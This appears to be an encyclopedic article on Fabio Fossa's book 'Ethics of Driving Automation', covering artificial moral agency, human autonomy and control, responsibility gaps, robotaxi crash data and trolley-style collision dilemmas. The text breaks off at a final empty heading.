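# Fabio Fossa's "Ethics of Driving Automation: Artificial Agency and Human Values"

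## The book and its idea of the automated vehicle as an artificial agent

*Ethics of Driving Automation* (2023), by Fabio Fossa, is a philosophical study of what happens to the moral side of driving when machines take over the task. The 148-page book is volume 65 of Springer's series Studies in Applied Philosophy, Epistemology and Rational Ethics. Fossa, a philosopher, was a post-doctoral researcher in the Department of Mechanical Engineering of the Politecnico di Milano when the book came out. Springer aims it at automotive engineers, computer scientists and moral philosophers, as well as industry, regulators and the general public.

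The publisher's description calls driving "undoubtedly a moral activity as a human act". Fossa asks whether machines that take over driving could pursue ethical goals on people's behalf or take moral decisions in their place. He also asks whether they would then be moral as people are, or in a way "similar to, but also remarkably different from, our own", and what role human responsibility would still have. Library catalogues list three chapters: "A Bumpy Ride", which introduces ethics and artificial agency in driving automation; "Safety First", on risks old and new; and "Data-Driven", on privacy, surveillance and manipulation. The list is probably incomplete, because the description also mentions moral judgment, control, responsibility and sustainability.

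### Automated vehicles and the European report of 2020

Driving automation is the transfer of some or all driving tasks from a person to a technical system. A connected and automated vehicle (CAV) also exchanges data. For example, it might receive a warning of ice from a car ahead or send its location to its manufacturer. Filippo Santoni de Sio, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, takes the term from a 2020 European report, which defines a CAV as a vehicle that has one of five levels of automation and can send or receive wireless information that improves its performance. The levels come from J3016, a standard set by the vehicle engineering body SAE International. The standard also has a level 0, for vehicles that leave the driving to a person.

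| SAE level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | The person drives; the system may warn or step in for a moment | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1, driver assistance | The system either steers or controls speed; the person does the rest | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2, partial | The system steers and controls speed; the person watches the road throughout | Lane centring together with adaptive cruise control |
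| 3, conditional | The system drives in certain conditions; the person takes over on request | A traffic-jam pilot on a motorway |
| 4, high | The system drives within set limits and needs nobody to take over | A robotaxi confined to one part of a city |
| 5, full | The system drives wherever and whenever a person could | A hypothetical car with no limits of place or weather |

The steps in driving automation matter for ethics because people hand over a different share of the driving at each one. A person using adaptive cruise control still decides how closely to pass a cyclist, while a passenger in a robotaxi doesn't.

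Fourteen experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the European report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. They based their recommendations on eight principles: non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good), dignity, personal autonomy, responsibility, justice, solidarity, and inclusive deliberation (giving people affected by the technology a say in decisions about it). Makers and regulators can follow all eight without first settling whether a vehicle is a moral agent, a question Fossa takes up in his work on artificial agents.

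### Handing over a moral task

Here, an artificial agent is a machine that carries out tasks without step-by-step human direction. The term does not imply that the machine has a mind or moral standing. Fossa developed his view of such machines in several papers before the book, and his reasoning starts from delegation.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), by Poulsen, Byford and six colleagues, including Fossa, discusses the reasons for building machines that take moral considerations into account. Fossa argues that some tasks require no moral agency when people do them, and that automating those tasks creates no need for moral machines. When a task does require moral agency, handing it to an unsupervised machine also hands over some of the moral work. Driving clearly requires it, since a driver chooses how much room to give a cyclist and how fast to pass a school.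 Driving software will leave some gap beside the cyclist whether or not anyone considered how wide it should be, so designers can't remove the moral part of driving by ignoring it.

Fossa (2020), in *Etica funzionale* ("functional ethics"), makes the same point with a recommendation algorithm. A person picking videos for somebody's children would leave out the offensive ones, and whoever delegates the picking to an algorithm delegates that judgement too. One remedy is to design the machine so that its outputs come close to those that human moral judgement would produce in the same circumstances. Researchers call such a machine an artificial moral agent, and the field that studies and tries to build these systems is machine ethics. Fossa grants other remedies, such as keeping the moral part of the task under human control, but accepts that a machine can serve moral ends. However, Fossa denies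 that a machine that does what a good driver would do is therefore moral in the way the driver is.

### Continuity and discontinuity

Fossa (2018) named the two positions in *Artificial moral agents*. The continuity approach holds that artificial and human moral agents have no significant qualitative difference and so belong to one class. Fossa finds radical versions of this approach in the work of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eric Dietrich. The discontinuity approach, which Fossa prefers, holds that the two are essentially different. Fossa's main allies here are the philosopher Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whose claims Fossa links to older ideas of Martin Heidegger and Hans Jonas about people and their technical products.

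In that paper, Fossa concluded that machine ethics needs the continuity approach as a postulate, even though the discontinuity approach gives a clearer picture of what the machines are. In *Etica funzionale*, Fossa instead argues that the field can start from the difference between people and machines, so rejecting continuity is no longer a reason to doubt machine ethics as a whole.

To show how artificial agency differs from human agency, Fossa examines a chart by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose *Moral Machines* (2009) is a standard work in the field. One axis measures a machine's independence from its operators and the other its sensitivity to values. Inert devices with moral effects, such as a gun's safety catch or a speed bump, are near the origin. Full moral agents, of which human beings are the only known examples, are in the far corner, and computing systems fill the space between.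 Fossa objects that the chart uses each term in the same sense for machines and humans, which makes improving a machine seem like moving it closer to human agency.

A classification by the philosopher James Moor is more useful. In it, an implicit ethical agent rigidly follows values that its designers built in, like a car that cannot exceed the speed limit. An explicit ethical agent evaluates several courses of action against parameters that represent values, acts on the result and can output an account of the computation. A car that compared the risk to a cyclist with the risk to oncoming traffic might qualify. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. These notions are notoriously difficult, and Fossa looks for a difference that does not depend on them.

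Fossa proposes that in human moral life, trying to live up to values is inseparable from asking which values deserve the effort. An explicit ethical agent only has to conform to values. People therefore have a direct relation to values, while artificial agents have a mediated one, because somebody has to settle the values before the machine can act on them. A CAV may find a way of protecting pedestrians that its engineers had not thought of, but the engineers or the law have already decided whether pedestrians' safety should outrank a passenger's punctuality.

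Machine learning looks like a counterexample, since a trained system extracts patterns from data that no programmer wrote down. Fossa answers with the example of a system that advises on mortgages. If it turns out to discriminate by skin colour, people go back and check the data rather than conclude that the rule against discrimination was a mistake. The system found a statistical regularity, which becomes a value only when people endorse it as one.

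Fossa describes the machine as fully heteronomous. In Kant's ethics, a heteronomous agent takes its values from outside instead of determining them by its own reason. Fossa argues that no person can be fully heteronomous. A soldier who "only followed orders" chose to follow them, which is why people still hold the soldier responsible. A machine doesn't choose to comply, so calling it heteronomous is not a criticism. We want a braking system to conform blindly, though the same conformity would alarm us in a person. People still have the difficult work of deciding whose values the machine should follow, turning those values into parameters without distorting them, and continuing to exercise their own moral judgement when machines do so much on its behalf.

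For vehicles now on the road the contrast is persuasive, but I would not call it watertight in principle.

Children too receive their values from others before they can question them. A "direct" relation must therefore mean an ability to revise values, and that ability may depend on the disputed capacities that Fossa hoped to leave aside. Fossa also holds that no increase in computing power could close the gap. This claim rests mostly on what people build such machines to do and on the fact that people have the final say over the machines' values. An engineer could still try to build a machine that revised its own aims. People would have good reasons to veto the result, but their veto would not show that the machine lacked moral agency.

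### What "the car decided to yield" means

The continuity approach is appealing partly because of language. In *Artificial Agency and the Game of Semantic Extension* (2021), Fossa examined the habit of describing machines in words that belong to living things. People say that a car "drives itself", a chatbot "listens", and an algorithm "knows" what its users like. Fossa thinks nobody can avoid this habit, because the words we use for tools leave too much out, technical jargon cannot replace ordinary speech, and engineers could hardly have imagined a self-driving car without thinking of a human driver.

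The danger is that speakers will treat the likeness between people and machines as a homology rather than an analogy. In an analogy, two things are alike but also differ in ways that matter. In what Fossa calls homology, one set of concepts describes both things completely, as if the machine were a duplicate of the person. Speakers tend towards homology when they use the same word for both, because the word looks the same in each use. Users may then expect care or trustworthiness from a machine. People may also start to judge human activities by the measurable standards that suit machines.

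Much of the sentence "the car decided to yield" is true of a CAV that stops for a pedestrian at a crossing. Sensors registered a person near the kerb, software predicted that the person would step out, and a planning program compared several manoeuvres and chose one that ended in a stop. If the pedestrian had turned away, the program would probably have chosen a different one. "The engineers decided to yield" would be less accurate, because no engineer had this pedestrian in mind, and no passenger pressed a pedal. "The brakes engaged" would leave out the choice among alternatives.

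Saying that the car "decided" to yield also suggests things that are false. A driver who yields recognises that the pedestrian has a claim, could have ignored it, and deserves thanks for yielding, just as they would deserve blame for not yielding. People set the weight that the car's program gives to pedestrians, so complaints that it is too low should go to those people. A listener who takes "decided" literally may complain to the wrong party, or assume that the car will show the same consideration in a situation its makers never thought about. The word can also change how people think about human driving. If yielding comes to mean only stopping at a safe distance, they may start to see the glance between driver and pedestrian as irrelevant. Fossa would advise keeping the word but explaining that the car selected a manoeuvre under priorities that people had set.

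### The functional case for moral machines

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders take a very different view in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They set aside consciousness and free will and look at how a system behaves at a chosen level of description. A system is an agent if it and its surroundings act on each other, if it can change its state without an outside prompt, and if experience can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. A CAV whose software learns could meet all these conditions. Floridi and Sanders do not blame such an agent, because they separate accountability, which applies to the source of a harm and justifies correcting it or switching it off, from responsibility, which requires intentions.

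Floridi and Sanders' best argument is that we can examine an agent's effects but not its inner life. If a CAV injures somebody through a fault that no engineer could have foreseen, they can identify the CAV as the source of the harm even though no person is guilty. Someone who reserves moral agency for people has to call the injury an accident or look for a person to blame.

A defender of Fossa can reply that we cannot tell from a vehicle's effects where the standard for judging them comes from. If a CAV brakes later for wheelchair users than for other pedestrians, engineers can retrain it, and that is accountability in Floridi and Sanders's sense. But somebody first has to judge that the difference is unjust, and the car takes no part in that judgement. Floridi and Sanders could answer that their definition relieves nobody of a duty, since the people who judge are moral agents too. The two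 sides therefore agree about most of the facts concerning vehicles, including that the machine has no guilt, but disagree about what "moral agent" should mean. Fossa's usage seems safer for public debate, because few people who hear the term will think only of a source of good and bad effects.

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle question another assumption of the functional tradition, that agency is purely a property of an individual system. The objection has some force for CAVs, whose behaviour depends on their makers, external data and other road users.

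### Later use of the distinction

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) take up the discontinuity approach in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*. Their chapter appeared in a collection that Fossa edited with Federico Cheli, so it is a friendly reception. They argue that computers manipulate symbols whose meaning only people supply. A picture labelled "cat" gives a machine no knowledge of cats, and no formula captures dignity. They conclude that machines do not deliberate about ethics, although their actions have ethical effects.

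Yet Evans and colleagues also insist that an automated vehicle is much more than a tool. They imagine a coffee machine that takes no coins and serves whomever its program selects, which turns out to be young men and never old women. The machine has no notion of age or gender, but people can rightly see discrimination in what it does. For what they call "spontaneously acting machines", good conduct by designers and users is not enough, and the program itself must contain limits on harm. They apply this to unavoidable collisions. Their view is compatible with that of Fossa, who warned in 2021 against reducing artificial agency to either simple tool use or organic life, and their example adds a clear reason why the tool description fails.

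*Ethics of Driving Automation* appears to have no published reviews, and its influence is easier to trace through Fossa's earlier papers. Fossa's 2018 article has 31 citations in Scopus, and other writers on machine ethics cite it for the point that AI systems do not determine their own purposes. Fossa has cited the book in later work on driving automation and has since moved closer to engineering practice. In *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, Fossa (2025) argues that the debate on human autonomy has focused too much on crash algorithms to help designers much, and examines automated route planning instead.

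## Human autonomy, control and responsibility

People who hand over the driving give up some decisions and gain some freedom. Fossa examined this exchange in a series of papers from 2022 onwards. Human autonomy here means a person's capacity to decide for themselves, not a vehicle's independence from a driver.

### Three kinds of driving decision

*Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* (Santoni de Sio and Fossa, 2023) uses a model by the traffic psychologist John Michon, who divided a driver's decisions into three levels. Operational decisions concern handling the car, such as how hard to brake. Tactical decisions concern manoeuvres in traffic, such as whether to overtake a cyclist now or wait for a wider stretch of road. Strategic decisions concern where to go, by which route and in what vehicle, and whether the trip is worth its costs and risks.

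Most of the moral choices in driving, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, are tactical, and drivers carry them out with the pedals and the wheel. A system that takes over both tactical decisions and control of the vehicle therefore takes over these moral choices too.

### The conflict of autonomies

*Autonomy and Automation* (Fossa, 2022) starts from the European report's principle of personal autonomy, which requires CAVs to protect people's capacity to decide about their movements and, more generally, to live by their own idea of a good life. Fossa argues that these two demands favour different vehicles.

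The argument from control has five steps:

1. People have a right to decide personal matters for themselves, and engineers or manufacturers have neither the right nor any special competence to do it for them.
2. Some driving decisions are personal or moral, such as how to treat pedestrians at a crossing or which roads to avoid for the sake of privacy.
3. A fully automated vehicle makes these decisions itself. Its passengers can at most set preferences in advance, and such indirect control may not be enough.
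4. In conditional automation the person and the system share control, so the person can still make some of the decisions.
5. Autonomy therefore favours conditional automation.

The argument from the good life has four:

1. Autonomy includes the freedom to pursue a good life, and much of a good life depends on being able to get about.
2. Automation could open private road travel to people who cannot drive because of a disability. It could also give drivers back their travel time and let them choose a home with less regard to where they work.
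3. Both benefits require full automation. Someone who cannot drive cannot take over from the system either, and someone who has to watch the road cannot do anything else.
4. Autonomy therefore favours full automation.

An engineer who wants to respect autonomy thus has reasons for two different car designs. Fossa does not choose between them, but asks philosophers for a clearer account of autonomy. In the meantime, he advises designers to look for possible threats to autonomy and reduce the harm.

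### How deep the conflict goes

The fourth step of the argument from control is the weakest. At SAE level 3, the system does all the driving while it is switched on, so the person no longer sets the gap beside the cyclist. The person can still take back the wheel, but a level 4 car with a steering wheel could allow that too. Driver assistance fits the argument better. Fossa (2024), in *Autonomia, automazione, mediazione* ("autonomy, automation, mediation"), gives the example of a system that helps drivers keep to a speed limit they have set, even when their attention slips. Another system might warn of a cyclist in the blind spot. Such devices strengthen a driver's control because tiredness and distraction also limit that control.

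The argument from the good life also needs qualifying. Santoni de Sio and Fossa point out that many people enjoy driving and value the freedom they find in it, so full automation would take away part of what they consider a good life. Fossa also argues that a self-driving car designed for the average customer excludes disabled people as much as a manual car does. A wheelchair user still has to get in, and a blind passenger still has to find the right car at the kerb. However, a level 4 robotaxi that covers a blind person's home city would already provide many of the benefits without level 5 automation.

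The conflict therefore depends on the user. A blind passenger has no driving decisions to lose, so only the argument from the good life applies. Both arguments apply to a commuter who can drive, but often on different stretches of road. The commuter may want to let the car drive in a motorway queue but take the wheel on a mountain pass. A car that allowed both would largely satisfy the two arguments.

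Some conflict remains. Nobody can read a novel while judging the distance to a cyclist. A whole society may also face this choice, for instance if regulators closed certain roads to manual driving or manufacturers stopped fitting steering wheels. This looks more like a recurring trade-off than a contradiction within the idea of autonomy.

Fossa's later work moves away from the choice between two SAE levels. Santoni de Sio and Fossa ask which form of automation would serve which part of autonomy, rather than the usual question of what each level leaves for the human driver. They hope for new kinds of cooperation that serve more than one part. A year later, Fossa was less hopeful about design and wrote that people must learn to manage the ambiguity because engineers cannot remove it. In *Autonomy-Enhancing Technologies?*, Fossa (2026) calls it a simplification to say that automation by itself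 makes people more autonomous, and treats making them so as a social and political task.

### A say in transport policy

Whoever settles these trade-offs for a society has power over how everyone travels. Santoni de Sio and Fossa therefore count the capacity to influence transport policy as a third dimension of autonomy. They say that if luxury car makers and technology companies lead development with wealthy, able-bodied drivers in mind, the promised gains for disabled people are unlikely to arrive. Engineers and officials also lack knowledge that people have about their own needs. Santoni de Sio and Fossa cite a 1980 example from the social scientist David Collingridge, in which road planners asked citizens where a new road should run but not whether they needed one. People should likewise be able to ask whether they need driving automation at all.

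However, a say in policy does not replace the other two dimensions. Someone who argues against compulsory speed limiters and loses the vote has taken part in the decision, but cannot speed up in an emergency if the limiter has no override. Public deliberation can make such a restriction legitimate, but the driver still loses some control.

### Automated route planning

Fossa's 2025 paper on route planning follows a method he had proposed with several colleagues. The method is to consider each vehicle function separately and ask whether users must keep control of it for their autonomy to be respected.

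After the passenger names a destination, the system computes several routes and selects the one that scores best on parameters its programmers chose, such as travel time. An ordinary navigation device does this too, but a driver can ignore its advice. A CAV also drives the route, so the passenger has much less chance to choose a different one.

Delegating route planning to an automated vehicle often helps passengers. They can reach an unfamiliar hospital without knowing the way, and the system has far more information about traffic jams and closed streets than a driver could collect. Fossa judges such effects by three conditions of autonomy that he takes from the philosopher John Danaher. People must be able to choose suitable means to their ends, have an adequate range of options, and be free from manipulation and unwanted interference. Automated route planning can give people better means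 to their ends and more options, but it also gives companies new ways to manipulate passengers.

Problems arise when the system serves the passenger's main aim but overlooks the details. The quickest route may run along roads where sensors collect personal data, or through a neighbourhood the passenger considers unsafe. A company could also plan routes that take likely customers past particular shops. Fossa holds that passengers should decide whether to see advertising and whether it may influence their route, because the consequences fall mainly on them.

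Route choices also affect everyone through congestion and energy use. A central traffic manager could reduce both by spreading vehicles across the network, but it would achieve less if every passenger insisted on a personal route. Fossa accepts that autonomy may sometimes have to give way to these shared goals, although central management would bring risks of surveillance and cyberattack.

Design can return some personal choices to users. Fossa suggests an interface where users set their own criteria, public information about which roads are monitored, and a clear request for consent to advertising. But preferences change with circumstances. A passenger who normally avoids a neighbourhood may want to cross it on an emergency trip to hospital, and one who doesn't usually mind passing the shops may object when late for work. Fossa concludes that engineers probably can't eliminate such mismatches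 from CAVs.

This may be too pessimistic about routes. A trip lasts minutes or hours, so the vehicle could display the road ahead and let the passenger reject a turn during the trip, without a steering wheel. There is no time for such an exchange when the vehicle must set its distance from a cyclist. The conflict between control and full automation therefore depends on the function as well as the user, and is milder for routes than for manoeuvres.

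Route choice also complicates the match between Michon's levels and the two arguments. As a strategic decision, it belongs with the good life that full automation is meant to serve, yet both the 2022 paper and the 2023 chapter list its loss among the threats to control over driving. A car that frees its passengers' time can still take strategic decisions away from them. Fossa assumes that passengers own their vehicles and notes that shared ones would need a separate discussion. The risk of losing these decisions may be greater in shared vehicles, since a robotaxi company has its own interest in where its cars go.

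### Meaningful human control

Autonomy concerns who should make a decision. A separate question is whether anybody controls the vehicle well enough to answer for what it does. Campaigners and governments first demanded "meaningful human control" in the debate on autonomous weapons, without agreeing on what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave the phrase a philosophical definition and extended it to cars. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and that they accept as their own.

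Under this definition, being present, or "in the loop", is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on contributes to the outcome but may have neither the information nor the options to change it. Meaningful control must meet two conditions.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that detected the snow in most of its wolf photographs, though it seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A car that recognised pedestrians only at marked crossings could likewise perform well for months and then fail to respond to a child in the road.

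Deciding which reasons are relevant is a moral question. For cars, the two philosophers include traffic law and some unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not an individual driver's unusual interpretation of them. Planners can help by changing the surroundings, for example by building separate lanes for vehicles that cannot deal safely with cyclists.

The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand two things: what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects. Suppose a car's programmers know its weaknesses but regard safety as the driver's responsibility, while the driver accepts responsibility but overestimates the car. The car is then outside meaningful human control because no one understands both things.

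Neither condition requires the person in control to be in the car. A robotaxi whose passengers choose only the destination may satisfy both, provided it responds to the reasons of lawmakers and of designers who understand it. Fossa cites the theory to support users' control, but only over decisions that are properly theirs. Santoni de Sio and Fossa add in a note that the theory requires some human being to be in control, not necessarily the driver. Meaningful human control therefore does not favour conditional automation as such. It also does not guarantee good conduct, since a system can faithfully track bad reasons.

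### When nobody seems to blame

A responsibility gap arises when an automated system causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed. In a fatal crash in 2016, a car's automated system mistook a large white truck for part of the sky. The engineers may not have foreseen this error, and the driver may not have known it was possible. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, list features of AI that make such cases more likely. Systems learn behaviour that nobody specified, and even their programmers may be unable to explain a decision. Because so many people deal with a system, none of them may feel responsible for it. When it runs with little supervision, they may notice harm only afterwards.

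The law can still make somebody pay. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that some forms of liability require only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A manufacturer might therefore owe the victim's family compensation even if nobody there deserved moral blame.

Several groups of people may still be to blame. Designers and programmers decide how the system works, managers decide when to sell it and how to advertise it, and officials set the conditions for its use. Owners, fleet operators and drivers decide when to rely on it.

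Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven choose among them by looking back from the harm to earlier decisions. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is to blame for choosing to drink before driving. Pilots have a duty to check beforehand whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot could not have discovered the fault, responsibility may pass to the people who designed or maintained the aircraft. Designers also have a duty to make such checks possible.

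Fossa argues that only people can be held responsible, since a vehicle that does not choose its values cannot deserve blame. He also connects responsibility with autonomy, writing that to treat people as free moral agents is to treat them as responsible to the extent that they can exercise their freedom. Chiodo (2021), in *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*, describes the temptation to escape the burden of individual responsibility by making technology a scapegoat.

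Yet even if a car cannot be to blame, that does not mean some person is to blame in every case. A responsibility gap is possible partly because the car cannot be blamed. Fossa's view better supports a duty to ensure in advance that somebody can fairly answer for the vehicle. For example, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that organisations record every relevant decision about design, use and policy, so that investigators can connect what a vehicle did with the people who made those decisions.

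### The driver who only supervises

The driver is often the easiest person to blame, but this may be unfair. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself, and whose maker advertises this. The driver must still stay alert throughout and take over on request. This driver formally has full authority, but may have lost track of the traffic or lost skill through lack of practice, and the alert may come too late. The researchers apply a rule from earlier work on human–machine systems that people's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. A driver who gets a warning one second before a collision has very little ability to prevent it, regardless of the terms of use.

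A manufacturer could reply that the driver switched the system on knowing that they had to supervise it, and is to blame because of that choice, as a drunk driver is for choosing to drink. This argument is convincing when the driver ignores clear warnings and watches a film, but much weaker when the driver tries to concentrate and fails. Most people know how alcohol affects a driver, but fewer know the effect of an hour of passive watching, and advertising may have encouraged drivers to trust the car.

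A more constructive reply is to make supervision work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want evidence about whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part in practice, and suggest new training and licensing where they are not. But attention is hard to sustain. Santoni de Sio and Fossa, citing accidents with Tesla and Uber vehicles, observe that shared-control designs require constant attention even when they include tools to keep the user focused.

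Manufacturers could also remove the supervisor, and the companies that build and run the vehicles could take responsibility. That would be fairer to the person in the seat, but it would give up the control that the argument for conditional automation was meant to protect. The objection weakens that argument either way, because a driver who only watches a system makes few of the decisions that Fossa wants to protect and may still be blamed for them, whereas a driver with good assistance keeps making those decisions.

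## Safety and decisions in unavoidable collisions

Safety is the most common argument for driving automation, and Fossa discusses it in the book's second chapter, "Safety First". The book's catalogue keywords include "Unavoidable Collisions". The publisher's description ends with a warning that automated vehicles "will not take the high road for us", which fits Fossa's discontinuity approach. His 2022 and 2024 papers apply similar ideas to crashes.

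### Old risks and new ones

The old risks come mainly from drivers, who get tired, look at their phones and drive drunk. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, cites a study that found driver error, impairment, fatigue or distraction in almost 90% of crashes. Automation would not prevent all of these crashes, because they may also have other causes, such as ice on the road, and because automated systems also make mistakes.

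Some of those mistakes are errors of perception. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, explains that the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object, and that it did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A human driver might have noticed her too late, but would probably have recognized her as a person.

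Handovers add another risk, because a person who has stopped watching the road may have to take over at short notice. A level 4 robotaxi avoids this problem.

Connected vehicles are also vulnerable to cyberattack, which the International Transport Forum treats as part of road safety in its report on automated vehicles. An attacker or a faulty software update could endanger far more people than one exhausted driver, because either could affect thousands of cars on the same day.

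### Crash records of driverless fleets

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven more driverless miles than any other US operator. It publishes its crash counts next to an estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results of another analysis, which uses insurance claims.

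| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own | About 271 million in five cities, to June 2026 | Average drivers in the same areas | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| Insurance Institute | About 50 million in four cities, 2021–2024 | About 222 billion miles in the same places and years | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes overall, but a higher rate in Austin |
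| Insurance claims | 25.3 million in four cities | All drivers, and drivers of the newest cars | 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers; 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars |

These figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injuries than average drivers in the cities they serve. Waymo's percentages imply about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark, and that gap is too large to be due to chance. The insurance comparison also makes it unlikely that the advantage comes only from automatic emergency braking and other equipment that new cars already have.

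Deaths are harder to compare. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have three or four fatal crashes in 271 million miles, so a single crash would change the comparison considerably. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

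A good record in one place also doesn't guarantee one elsewhere. Engineers call the conditions in which a system can drive safely its operational design domain (ODD). Hölzer coins the term "ODD fallacy" for the assumption that a car that drives safely in one domain will do so in others. The Austin result is a reason to take this warning seriously.

Other operators may do worse than Waymo, but as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out, researchers can calculate crash rates only for companies that publish their mileage. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) roughly estimates that, for all US vehicles at SAE levels 3 to 5, the rate of incidents with injury or property damage fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. The number of incidents nearly doubled, however, because the distance driven more than tripled. Human drivers have about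 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, but the two rates are not comparable because the human figure leaves out many minor crashes.

A robotaxi that is safer than the average driver might not be safer than a sober, alert driver with good assistance systems, because the average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Hölzer quotes advocates of Vision Zero, the European Union's aim of eliminating road deaths by 2050, who think an alert driver with such systems could under certain conditions be at least as safe as full automation. The Waymo data do not show whether this is true.

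Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* cites a German ethics code that lets the state license automated systems only if they are expected to reduce harm. Waymo's cars appear to meet that condition where they now drive. Hölzer warns that a system could reduce total harm while shifting risk from people in cars to people outside them. Waymo's record shows no sign of this for pedestrians, since Quartz reports 93% fewer crashes injuring them. But some collisions will still happen, and somebody has to decide what the car should do in them.

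### From the trolley problem to crash software

In the best-known trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. The trolley problem is to explain why many people accept this but reject other ways of killing one person to save five, such as pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

A similar choice seems to arise when a car can no longer stop in time and must, for instance, either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and harm its passenger. A human driver would react by reflex, but an automated car's response depends on its software. LaCroix notes that engineers must therefore program or train some response, however rare the situation.

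The Moral Machine experiment made the comparison famous. In this online survey, people made about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. They tended to favour people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. In earlier surveys by members of the same team, respondents wanted other people's cars to minimise total harm but their own car to protect its passengers. In 2016 a Mercedes representative said that the company's cars would put their occupants first, but he withdrew the remark after a public outcry.

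Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, sets out several differences between the trolley problem and accidents involving autonomous vehicles. The bystander in the trolley problem knows exactly who will die on each track, whereas a car has only estimates of what is in front of it, how people will move and how badly a collision would hurt them. In the Tempe crash, a rule to spare people before objects would have helped little while the software could not reliably identify Herzberg as a person.

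Philosophy teachers usually tell students discussing the trolley problem to ignore whether the bystander would go to prison. After a real crash, people immediately ask who is responsible, and several groups may share the blame. The people on the trolley tracks are also equally innocent, whereas in a real crash one road user may have caused the danger by driving recklessly. The philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm argue that such a person may have to bear more of the risk.

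The bystander in the trolley problem makes one choice on the spot, but engineers and regulators choose a general policy months or years before a collision. They have time to consult the public and test the results, so they cannot excuse a bad policy by saying they had to react quickly.

### What dilemmas are good for

Nyholm divides the debate about the comparison with trolley cases into three disputes, one of which is whether the comparison is morally acceptable at all. The Moral Machine researchers argue that surveys are necessary, because people will not use a car whose crash behaviour appals them, and its safety benefits will be lost. The bioethicist John Harris replies that societies should settle matters of life and death through careful legal and moral deliberation rather than gut reactions to cartoons. Allen Wood objects to trolley cases in general, because the real moral issue is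 usually how people came to be in such a situation. This objection is useful in designing cars, because engineers can do more for a child who might run out from behind a parked van by making the car slow down beforehand than by ranking the child against a passenger.

Philosophers also disagree about whether these dilemmas are realistic. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car going too fast to avoid a crash is also going too fast to make a meaningful choice. Rebecca Davnall argues that for a car in working order, braking hard is always safer than swerving. Geoff Keeling defends the dilemmas as idealisations, like the ideal gas law, which no actual gas obeys exactly. A dilemma can show, for example, that we care about both the number of victims and who created the danger. But engineers cannot use it to compare a small chance of a death with a large chance of a broken leg.

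The remaining dispute is whether engineers can learn anything from the philosophical literature on trolley cases. Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that it offers little on risk and responsibility. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White think that early papers by Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson help to distinguish people already involved in a danger from bystanders whom a swerve would bring into it. Nyholm concludes that comparing crashes with trolley cases should be one method among several. He argues that even where the comparison fails, working out why shows what matters in real crashes.

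Fossa and Tamburrini (2022) argue in *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles. From Moral Dilemmas to Social Trade-offs* that dilemmas about vehicles point to questions for public deliberation and trade-offs between competing values, which helps people identify policies and software specifications. A case in which a car can save either its passenger or a pedestrian would show that a society has to decide how much risk each may impose on the other. This is more useful than searching the case for a correct answer. It also avoids a mistake that LaCroix finds in machine ethics, where some researchers use dilemmas as benchmarks even though a program that matches the majority answer in a survey has only matched an opinion, which may be wrong.

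### Public opinion or the brake

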